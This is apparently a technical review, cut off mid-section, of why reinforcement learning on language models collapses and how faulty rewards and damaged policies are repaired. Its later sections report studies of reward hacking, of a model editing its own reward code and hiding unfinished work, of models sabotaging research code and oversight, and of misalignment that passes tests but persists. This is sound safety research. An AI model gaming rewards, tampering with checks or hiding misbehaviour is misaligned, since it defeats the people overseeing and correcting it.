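In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 8,000 mathematics problems, using a modified version of GRPO with eight answers per problem. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the model's accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 60.8% to 0.2%, and it stayed near zero afterward. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that put the final result in a box, where the checking program looks for it, fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates around the collapse contained no signal from the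 rewards, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the failure sustained itself.

This was a single run. It also gives little evidence of whether the model could still do mathematics, because an answer without a box gets no credit, regardless of what else it contains.

### Format collapse in tool use

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, argue that a model can lose the ability to format its answers correctly but keep the underlying skill. In their tasks, a model helps a user by calling tools, for example to check a flight's price, book it and fetch the invoice. The model must mark the start and end of each call, and the end of its turn, with control tokens, which software reads as instructions. The reward is 1 if the model completes the whole conversation correctly and 0 otherwise.

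After GRPO training on 300 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark for tool use, two small models succeeded less often on other BFCL tasks. The success rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 3.5% to 0%, and that of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 12.5% to 1.5%. In Qwen2.5, stray markers first appeared inside ordinary sentences. Later, most of its outputs opened a tool call and immediately ended the turn.

To find out what abilities remained, Hao and colleagues tested the collapsed Qwen2.5 on a second benchmark, ACEBench, which has unfamiliar tools. In Qwen's usual format for tool calls, the collapsed model scored 0.0 and the original model 31.6. In ACEBench's own format, the collapsed model scored 24.75 and the original 26.00. Changing the format of the request restored most of the score without any training. This resembles the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues described, in which a model keeps its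 knowledge but no longer uses it.

The comparison is good evidence that the collapsed model kept the simple tool-use skills it had before training. It does not show that anything learned during reinforcement learning survived, because in the other format the collapsed model was no better than the original. It also shows nothing about tasks with several turns, which the training was meant to improve, because both models scored zero on those in ACEBench's format. A more direct test would be to prevent the collapsed model from ending its turn immediately after opening a tool call. If the skills are intact, its score in the usual format should recover without further training.

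Continued training did not restore the model. The GRPO runs included a small penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. This penalty still pulls the policy towards its old behaviour when a group's rewards are all equal. Even so, the divergence stayed high after the collapse.

### What interleaved fine-tuning improved and what it cost

When every sampled attempt at a task fails, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, but demonstrations can supply a signal. Hao and colleagues alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct solutions to such tasks. For Qwen2.5, the reinforcement learning came in rounds of 50, 100 and 150 steps. In a second version, the model also learned to write analyses of its attempts, using examples that GPT-5-mini had generated.

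The table gives Qwen2.5's average scores. The two ACEBench columns test unfamiliar tools.

| Training | BFCL | ACEBench, Qwen's format | ACEBench, its own format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO alone (collapsed) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| SFT alone | 16.75 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.25 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Interleaved, correct solutions | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Interleaved, with written analyses | 25.75 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

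Interleaving gave the best results on the benchmark the models trained for. But both interleaved models did worse than the original model on unfamiliar tools, and the loss was largest in the unfamiliar format, where even the collapsed model scored twice as high as the better interleaved model. Imitation had made the skill depend on one notation. Demonstrations in several formats might reduce this loss, but the experiment used only one format.

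Including the demonstrations in a group of eight answers did not work. The BFCL score was 1.5 when one answer was a correct solution from the dataset, and 0.0 when two answers came from prompts with hints. Hao and colleagues suspect that answers from outside the model's own distribution shifted its outputs too quickly.

A single round of SFT at the start was not always enough either. It raised Qwen3 from 12.5 to 20.0, but later reinforcement learning reduced the score to zero, probably because of a small mismatch in format. Qwen3's format has a reasoning section before each answer, and the prompt contains an empty one even when reasoning is off. The reinforcement learning prompts included this section, but the SFT examples did not. With interleaved training, Qwen3 reached 23.25 with correct solutions and 19.5 with the analyses.

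All the interleaved runs started from the original models, so they show that collapse can be prevented. They may also include some repair, since each round of fine-tuning could correct malformed calls that had appeared in the round before. Testing whether collapse can be reversed would require fine-tuning the collapsed Qwen2.5. The experiments do include one recovery in the other direction, where reinforcement learning brought out a skill that fine-tuning had suppressed. Qwen2.5 did badly after fine-tuning on a different tool-use dataset, then improved substantially with GRPO.

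### Loss of entropy

A model can also stall while its answers are well formed, because they have all become alike. Engineers usually track this with the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over all the tokens the model writes. Cui, Zhang and colleagues studied it in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They summarise their findings in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library. Across their training runs, performance *R* followed entropy *H* closely:

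*R* = −*a* × exp(*H*) + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The highest performance the formula allows is *b* − *a*, at zero entropy. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.9. As entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.1, performance rises from 0.54 to 0.68. The remaining 0.1 of entropy can add only another 0.02. On this account, the model pays for its progress with entropy and stops improving when it has none left to spend.

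The spending happens because training mostly strengthens tokens that were already likely. If Δ*z* is the change an update makes to each token's score, the change in entropy at that point in the text is approximately

change in entropy ≈ −covariance(log-probability, Δ*z*)

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.325. Raising the likely token's score by 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.306, while raising the rare token's score by the same amount instead increases it to 0.345. A successful answer is mostly likely tokens, so the covariance tends to be positive and the entropy declines.

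Cui and colleagues therefore limit updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov removes those tokens' gradients, and KL-Cov penalises changes in their probabilities. "Clip-higher", a technique from DAPO, raises only the upper clipping limit so that the probabilities of rare tokens can increase more in each update. The table compares average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
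|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These are the printed averages, but a plain average of the seven listed scores differs by up to 1.3 points and puts Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov on the smaller model. The gains were larger on the model with 32 billion weights, where KL-Cov scored about 15 points above GRPO on each of two hard competition tests. When ordinary GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times higher.

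Later experiments weaken the case for using entropy to judge a model's health. Yu and colleagues trained models of two sizes with six algorithms and found that entropy did not predict which models would be most accurate. With one algorithm, GTPO, entropy fell almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the 7B model still scored 71.0% on MATH500. The 7B run that collapsed to 0.2% used Clip-Cov, a method meant to keep entropy from falling.

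Average entropy is hard to interpret because it mixes successful and failed answers:

average entropy = success rate × entropy in successes + failure rate × entropy in failures

Suppose the entropy is 0.2 in successful answers and 0.5 in failed ones. If the success rate rises from 40% to 80%, average entropy falls from 0.38 to 0.26, although neither kind of answer has become less varied. Failed answers had higher entropy than successful ones in all twelve final models that Yu and colleagues compared. Average entropy can therefore fall because the model makes fewer mistakes or because it abandons correct methods it previously used, and only the second leaves it with fewer alternatives.

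*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on such training, reports that low entropy accompanied useful sharpening in some runs, while in a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high and accuracy fluctuated. In another run, Clip-Cov brought an early improvement, but response length later collapsed. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes how remedies for low entropy can raise it so much that random variation obscures the learning signal. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports swings between very low and very high entropy, with irreversible loss of performance, and finds the best results at an intermediate level.

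### Why varied answers disappear

Maximising the average reward can make a model's answers less varied, even when the alternatives are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show this for a softmax policy under exact gradient flow. Each answer's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, so the more common of two equally good answers gains faster.

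Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and all wrong answers are treated as a single outcome with probability 0.5. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, but the more common one's score initially rises at 0.15 per unit of time and the other's at 0.10. By the time the wrong outcome has fallen to 1%, the more common answer is almost five times as likely as the other, up from 1.5 times. The divergence slows as the wrong outcome disappears, because the advantages shrink with it. The paper's description of the divergence as exponential is therefore too strong for this case.

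Sinha and colleagues counter collapse onto a single outcome by dividing each answer's reward by the share of its group that reached the same outcome. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, and four of eight answers reach one correct outcome while a single answer reaches another, each of the four gets 2 and the single answer gets 8. On a small grid with several equally good goals, their method reached all of them, while GRPO settled on one.

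Preserving variety may also help a model learn new tasks later. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with its methods for controlling entropy stayed easier to train in new environments. These methods act throughout training, but a model that has already lost its variety needs a source of different answers. One source is a higher sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities as the model writes. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, a temperature of 1.2 raises the rarer one to about 0.003. NVIDIA's researchers found that a higher temperature delayed the decline of entropy but did not stop it.

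### Repetitive reasoning in agents

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss of variety in language models that act over several turns. The researchers trained a model with half a billion weights on three simple tasks: choosing between two gambles, pushing boxes in the puzzle Sokoban, and crossing a slippery frozen lake. In the gambling task, the model at first reasoned in varied ways about what the options might mean, but later it repeated a few fixed phrases and its reward collapsed. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap.

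The spread of rewards within groups often shrank before the average reward fell. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped at step 40 and the reward collapsed at step 90. In Sokoban the two fell together near step 10, so the spread does not always give early warning. Spikes in gradient size tended to come last, and Wang and colleagues consider recovery unlikely after them. They base this on runs of at most 200 steps in which they attempted no repair, so these runs don't show whether a repair would have worked.

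Their main remedy is to train only on the prompts with the widest spread of rewards. On the frozen lake task, keeping the top 75% of prompts delayed the PPO agent's collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. The filter was active from the start of training. It would do little for a model that fails every attempt, because every prompt would have a spread of zero.

Shorter reasoning alone does not indicate a collapse. In the gambling task, the average length of the reasoning fell from 66 to 18 tokens over 200 steps, even with a stabilised version of the algorithm, which solved the task perfectly. In Sokoban, models did about as well without written reasoning as with it. When the reward depends on the final result, training does not favour reasoning that has no effect on that result.

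### When two programs disagree about probabilities

Some instability comes from the software. To save time, engineers generate answers with one program, an inference engine such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as Megatron. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they give slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the model learns from answers generated by a slightly different policy.

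An importance weight corrects for the difference:

weight = probability in the training program ÷ probability in the generating program

Suppose the training program gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each, while the generating program gives them 0.6 and 0.4. A hundred samples contain about 60 of the first answer and 40 of the second. Their weights are 0.83 and 1.25, so each answer counts as about 50 samples, which matches the training program's probabilities.

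The weight of an answer is the product of its tokens' weights, so small errors compound. If the training program's probability is 1% higher at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight of the whole answer is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Random errors of 1% in either direction partly cancel, typically leaving a weight between 0.73 and 1.37 after 1,000 tokens and between 0.37 and 2.7 after 10,000. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the two programs' probabilities differed little on average but by up to 1.0 for extreme tokens, where one program gives a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

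Engineers limit the damage by capping large weights or by discarding the samples that have them. With a limit of 2, an answer with a weight of 5 is either given a weight of 2 or discarded. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier results with both methods. Capping the weight of each token prolonged training but did not fully stabilise it. Discarding whole answers was more stable, but the model learned slowly. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics problems, uses the geometric mean of an answer's token weights to decide whether to reject it. That mean is 1.01 for the answer with a weight of 21,000, so the rule does not reject answers merely for being long.

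Qi and colleagues trace the mismatch to the number format. The usual 16-bit format, BF16, covers a wide range of values but spaces them coarsely. The next number it can represent above 1 is 1.0078. The older FP16 format has a narrower range but steps eight times finer, so its next number above 1 is 1.00098. Very small gradients can round to zero in FP16, but engineers avoid this by multiplying the loss by a large factor and dividing the gradients by the same factor afterwards.

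According to Qi and colleagues, switching both programs to FP16 nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable, with higher rewards across several algorithms and model families. Without further training, one model they tested solved about 30% of a set of competition problems in either format, so the benefit does not come from better answers with the same weights. FP16 also removes a problem that changing the weights cannot correct, which arises because the engineer trains the model in one program and deploys it in another.

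Finer rounding cannot remove every cause of the mismatch between the generating and training programs. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists others, including a common setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. If those tokens have a total probability of 0.95, a token with a reported probability of 0.38 had a 40% chance of selection. The generating program may also be using older weights than the training program. According to the paper, rounding differences stay roughly constant during training, while the gap from old weights changes with each update. A gap that widens before a collapse therefore suggests outdated weights. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes another remedy for models that send each token through a few selected subnetworks, or experts. The training program reuses the generating program's choice of experts.

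Such a correction leaves the collapsed weights unchanged, so an engineer who finds a mismatch would probably also have to restore an earlier checkpoint. The engineer can check whether the mismatch preceded the collapse by running saved answers through both programs at several checkpoints from before it.

Averages may hide such warnings. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes tool-using agents whose average reward, entropy and KL divergence all looked stable while extreme probability ratios became more common, but only in text that followed a tool's output. These ratios compare the current policy with a reference policy, rather than comparing two programs. The experiments were small and short, but they suggest that measuring text before and after tool calls separately could help detect instability before a deep collapse leaves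 few options.

### Replacing the reference model

NVIDIA's prolonged training, known as ProRL, intervenes when progress stalls. *Scaling Up RL* describes the procedure for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The training objective includes a small penalty for moving away from a reference model:

objective = GRPO objective − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

with β = 0.0001. At first, the reference is the model from which training started. As the policy improves, it moves away from that model, and the penalty can come to dominate the objective and hold back further learning. The engineers then replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clear the optimiser's running averages.

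A hard reset replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy and clears the optimizer's running averages. It leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so the model keeps what it has learned. Suppose the policy uses a certain method with probability 0.9 and the old reference used it with probability 0.1. The KL divergence for this choice is 1.76 nats. After the reset, the divergence is zero, and the policy can change further without being penalized for past changes. Clearing the averages guards against the oversized steps that stale ones can cause.

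The most relevant evidence comes from the end of the first of eight training runs in *Scaling Up RL*. When the engineers extended that run, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. They then did a hard reset of the reference policy and the optimiser and continued with the same settings, and the validation scores improved again. NVIDIA presents this as a recovery, but *Scaling Up RL* does not specify which policy weights the second run started from. If they came from before the drop, the engineers also performed a rollback, which alone could explain why the score returned. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of resetting the reference policy from that of resetting the optimiser, because the engineers reset both together.

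Later runs also changed other parts of the training. In the third, the model began to repeat its answers without ending them, so the engineers added a penalty for answers that did not end properly, and the responses became somewhat shorter. They then raised the group size from 16 to 32, with two more hard resets, and finally allowed longer answers. Over the whole programme, the model improved by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. These gains show that training can continue for a long time with such interventions, but it is unclear how much the new references contributed.

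A new reference could make a collapsed model harder to repair. If the reference is a copy made after the collapse, the penalty will favour the collapsed behaviour and discourage a return to the old one. With the original reference, the penalty at least pushes the model towards its old behaviour, although in Hao's runs, which used the same β, it was too weak to restore the tool calls. An engineer who wants both a new reference and a repair should therefore use a copy from before the collapse.

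## Repairing the reward and retraining the policy

The collapses described so far showed up as a fall in reward or in test scores. If the reward is faulty, however, an agent's return can keep rising while its work gets worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking when the agent exploits a particular loophole. *What Broke & Why* describes a language model that was rewarded for correct answers and given bonuses for certain behaviours. At step 1,302, its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell.

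Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the bonuses come to at most 0.5. A careful style of answer that is right 60% of the time and collects 0.1 in bonuses earns 0.70 on average. A showy style that is right 40% of the time and collects every bonus earns 0.90, so training favours it. According to *What Broke & Why*, changing the size of the bonuses only moves the problem elsewhere, and the remedy is to give them only for correct answers. The careful style then earns 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66 and the showy one 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60. But a showy style that was right half the time would still earn more than the careful one, at 0.75, so the bonuses also have to be small.

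An engineer who finds such a fault has to correct the reward and then change the policy that learned from it. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. To check either, the engineer needs a measure of true performance other than the return, such as accuracy on held-out problems or human judgments.

### Learning a correction from comparisons

One way to correct a reward is to keep it and learn what to add. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their version preference-based reward repair (PBRR):

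corrected reward = original reward + correction

A neural network computes the correction from a state, the action taken there and the next state. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward, then collects episodes from that policy and from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A judge picks the better episode in each pair, and the program fits the correction to all the judgements so far.

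To turn returns into predicted judgements, PBRR uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is also standard for training the reward models of language models:

probability that the judge prefers episode A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(return of B − return of A))

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars is rewarded for the average speed of traffic. The cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp because this speeds up the traffic already on the motorway. The faulty reward gives this episode a return of 10 and an episode with normal merging a return of 8, which implies only a 12% chance that the judge will prefer merging. Raising this to 88% requires the merging episode's return to be 2 points higher than the blocking episode's instead of 2 points lower. The correction could add 4 points to the merging episode or subtract 4 from the blocking one, and the judgement alone does not determine which.

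PBRR settles this with two penalties. The correction network minimises

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × *P* + λ₂ × *Q*

The preference loss is small when the corrected reward predicts the judgements well. The penalty *P* is the average of the squared corrections to both episodes, over pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. The penalty *Q* is the average squared correction to the preferred episode, over pairs that it ranked wrongly. In the motorway example, adding 4 points to the merging episode incurs a penalty of 16λ₂, while taking 4 from the blocking episode incurs none. The method therefore assumes that a faulty reward usually scores bad behaviour too highly. Both penalties shrink over the rounds in case that assumption is wrong.

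The penalties matter because the reference policy may be mediocre. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the penalties, the corrected reward was too high for the reference policy's poor actions, and results became worse and less stable in all four test environments. The environments were an established set of tasks with known faults in their rewards.

| Task | Fault in the reward | What the agent learned |
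|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | To keep strict rules when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | To save money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Motorway traffic | Counts only average speed | To block the on-ramp |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler's square | To leave some tomatoes dry |

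After two rounds of judgements, PBRR did much better than every alternative on three of the tasks and matched the best one on traffic. By the end, on every task, it had matched or beaten all the alternatives and its policies were better than the reference policy. The alternatives included learning a new reward from scratch and training on the faulty reward while keeping the policy close to the reference. Each result is an average of only three runs.

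PBRR needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, but still too many to collect from human experts at a reasonable cost. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore simulated the comparisons using the true reward and added random errors. Human experts may make systematic errors, which the reward correction would also learn.

Under strong assumptions, including error-free judgements, a policy that remains the best under the corrected reward from one round to the next is guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference policy. This is because a worse policy would lose its comparisons, and the corrected reward would then have to rank it below the reference, so it could not remain the best. The guarantee does not extend to finding the best possible policy.

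New policies trained on the corrected reward with different random seeds also did well. With longer training, their performance held or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse on insulin dosing. A correction is most reliable for the kinds of behaviour that the judge has compared, and further training can lead a policy to behave in ways the judge has not compared.

### When a policy exploits the corrected reward

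The same thing happens with language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested whether better training data would fix a reward model that a policy had exploited. Its method, Dynalize, lists the behaviours involved and gives examples of each, which the researchers used to train a new reward model. A policy trained on the new model improved at first on MindEval, a separate test, then declined while its reward kept rising, as before. The paper instead recommends finding and penalising new exploits as they appear during training, which avoids retraining the reward model or restarting the policy.

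A penalty applies only to the hacks that a detector catches. In the experiments of *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), a penalty on detectable hacks led policies to hack in ways the detector missed. Suppose an honest solution earns 0.6 on average and two tricks earn 1 each. If the detector catches only one trick and a penalty lowers its return to zero, the other trick still earns the most. The true rate of hacking may then not fall at all, even though the measured rate falls to zero. The paper instead confines the unwanted behaviour to one part of the network, so that an engineer can remove it afterwards.

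### Four rounds of new reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy, is trained on the scores of a reward model, which is itself trained on people's comparisons of answers. If the policy's answers move far from those people compared, it can find some that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore often collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, and train the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied whether this repairs the reward and whether it improves a policy that has already exploited the old reward model.

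Their policy was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million weights, trained with SFT to follow instructions. The reward models had 70 million weights, or 160 million in some experiments. A reward model with 7 billion weights replaced human judges. It made the comparisons and supplied the measure of true quality, which the researchers call the gold score. In each of four rounds, the policy answered 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the comparisons and then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

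The reward models improved over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence when each round restarted from the SFT model. Training each reward model on comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

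With the small models, averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models so far worked no better than using the latest reward model. With models of 160 million weights, averaging the scores came close to combining all the comparisons.

### Three starting points for the policy

A better reward model still has to train a policy, and Wolf and colleagues compared three places to start. They could restart each round from the SFT model, continue from the last policy, or interpolate between the weights at the beginning and end of the previous round:

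new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous final weights

Setting η to 1 means continuing from the last policy, and setting it to 0 means always returning to the SFT model. With η = 0.5, if the first round moves a weight from its SFT value of 1.0 to 2.0, the second round starts from 1.5. If the second round then raises the weight to 2.5, the third starts from 2.0. Interpolation here halves the change made in each round, but the remaining half of a bad first round's change stays in every later starting point unless training reverses it.

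Restarting from the SFT model was the most robust choice. Interpolation improved steadily on average, but it did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most and did not fully match restarting. Interpolation did better with the larger reward model.

Continuing from the last policy was the least successful approach. The reward models were trained on a sample of the comparisons from all rounds. The policy overoptimised in the first and second rounds and did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the SFT model, with comparisons sampled in the same way, improved every round. The restarted policies are a more informative benchmark than zero, because Bradley–Terry comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so zero may have no special meaning.

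This comes close to testing whether a damaged policy can be repaired, since the policy had already gone wrong when the new reward model was introduced. However, the two groups trained on different rewards, because each group's new comparisons came from its own latest policy. The group that continued therefore collected its comparisons from a damaged policy. If that policy gave two nearly identical answers to an instruction, the judge's choice between them would have taught the reward model little. Poorer reward models may therefore explain some of the failure. Training the damaged policy on a reward model from the restarted group would separate this explanation from damage to the policy itself.

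### Why a better reward may not change the policy

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failed recovery to a loss of entropy from prolonged training. Suppose the damaged policy gives one kind of stock answer 99.9% of the time. A set of 256 answers then contains no alternative 77% of the time, so even if the new reward model gives the stock answer a low score, the policy has the same difficulty as the two-action agent that hardly ever tried the good action. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, for example by raising the sampling temperature at the start of a round.

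The KL penalty can add to the problem, for example when engineers use a collapsed model as the reference. With interpolation, the penalty measured distance from each round's starting weights rather than from the SFT model, although it was weak at a strength of 0.0001.

Restarting avoids both problems but discards everything the policy learned in earlier rounds. A language model loses less this way than a control agent does in a full reset, because it restarts from the SFT model, which can already write. Wolf and colleagues note that restarting also limits how far the policy can improve.

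The models in this study were very small by current standards. Wolf and colleagues justify this by citing earlier evidence that a policy's size does not change the shape of its overoptimisation curve. But that evidence concerns the decline, not the recovery, and a larger model might keep more alternatives to its stock answers and so recover more easily. The simulated judge is also more consistent than a group of people would be, and a policy could in principle exploit the judge's errors as well.

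### Misbehaviour that outlasts its reward

When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it could return to a version that had never been trained on the new reward signal. If a developer has no such version, or has one that lacks skills it wants to keep, it has to retrain the misbehaving policy to remove the misbehaviour.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, published in 2024 by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early study of retraining with a corrected reward. They trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. The first rewarded flattery, and a later one let the model alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. In a final task that the model had not trained on, it could edit the code that calculated its own reward, and it did so in well under 1% of trials. They then corrected the reward on the early tasks and retrained the model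 not to exploit them, which made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) used coding tasks from the company's real training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on such tasks, and reinforcement learning then taught it to use them. The model also began to misbehave in ways that had not been rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Adding more varied prompts to the safety training worked better.

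Another effective measure, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. The technique prevents this spread but does not repair a model in which it has already happened.

*IR³* (2026) proposes four repairs that do start from a model that has learned to hack. It first infers a reward from the model's behaviour and divides it into a clean part and a hacking part. An engineer can then retrain the model on the clean part alone, or subtract the hacking part as a penalty. The third option adjusts the penalty automatically:

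λ ← max(0, λ + α × (average hacking reward − ε))

where λ is the strength of the penalty, α sets how fast it changes, and ε is the most hacking reward that the engineer will accept, usually 10–20% of the original amount. If the model starts at 1.0 and ε is 0.15, the penalty grows until the average falls to 0.15, and relaxes if it falls further.

The fourth option avoids reinforcement learning and instead trains the model to imitate those of its own answers that contain little hacking. This takes less compute, but it works only if the model does not hack every time, so it depends on the variety that Wolf's damaged policies had lost.

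### Reversing emergent misalignment

Researchers found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later found, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that it is surprisingly easy to undo in some cases.

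Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and tested it with 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged whether each answer showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The researchers then trained the misaligned model on good examples for 35 steps, with four examples per step. After training on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. After training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, 0.5% were misaligned.

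The repair was less complete on other tests. On a broader set of questions, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original domain undo more of the harmful training, while examples from other domains mainly stop its effects from spreading.

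To see what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features. Each feature is a direction in that activity, and many correspond to a recognisable idea. One feature that was active in text by morally dubious characters became more active in every misaligned model. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed the misalignment. They suggest that the model had learned to imitate many characters before fine-tuning, and that training on insecure code strengthened the unpleasant ones. If so, the good behaviour was still there, which would explain why so few examples brought it back.

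Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, adjusted single features in misaligned versions of four open models and brought their rates of misalignment close to those of the original models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other features weaken in misaligned models, and that strengthening some of them restores good behaviour. These adjustments act while the model is running and do not change its weights, so the misalignment would presumably return if an engineer switched them off.

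### Why some repairs succeed and others fail

Wang's models recovered within 35 steps, while Wolf's policies had not recovered after thousands. An important difference is that Wang's team showed the model correct answers to imitate, whereas Wolf's policies received only scores for their own answers and had to find the correct ones themselves. Reviving a rare action by reward alone is slow for the same reason. The damage also differed, in that GPT-4o had trained briefly on one narrow set of examples, while Wolf's much smaller policies had gone through many rounds of PPO. Wang and colleagues warn that their result covers only this type of misalignment.

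Reinforcement learning can also produce emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate advice, it became misaligned on unrelated questions. But they tested the remedy, training on a few good examples, on a model damaged by supervised fine-tuning, so their result does not establish that it would repair a model damaged by a faulty reward.

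Whether a model appears to have recovered depends partly on the test. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, and it scored 0% on the 44 questions even though it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A low score on those questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has recovered from reward hacking. Anthropic's model likewise passed chat tests while misbehaving as an agent.

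*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same pattern in the treatment itself. Mixing harmless data into the harmful training, or training on harmless data afterwards, could hide emergent misalignment without removing it. The models behaved well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt contained cues from the harmful training. In one experiment, a model was trained first on insecure code and then on helpful, honest and harmless conversations, a procedure close to Wang's. Inoculation prompting also left some models misaligned when the cues were present. Training on the model's own outputs generally reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

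A test can easily miss misbehavior that remains only on certain prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of its answers, and retraining on general conversation stops this except where the prompt resembles a coding task. If one test question in fifty resembles a coding task, the measured rate falls from 20% to 0.4%. An engineer would probably call the model repaired, although nothing has changed for a user who asks it for code. A better test would use the same questions with and without cues from the harmful training, both before and after the repair.

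### Automated searches for a repair

Testing repairs one at a time is slow, and researchers have begun to use AI systems for the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would correct ten faults, including reward hacking, sycophancy and deception. The faulty models were open and had roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each proposed method got about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and most of their methods trained the faulty model on a selection of its own outputs.

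Each fault had three to five tests, and the score for a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

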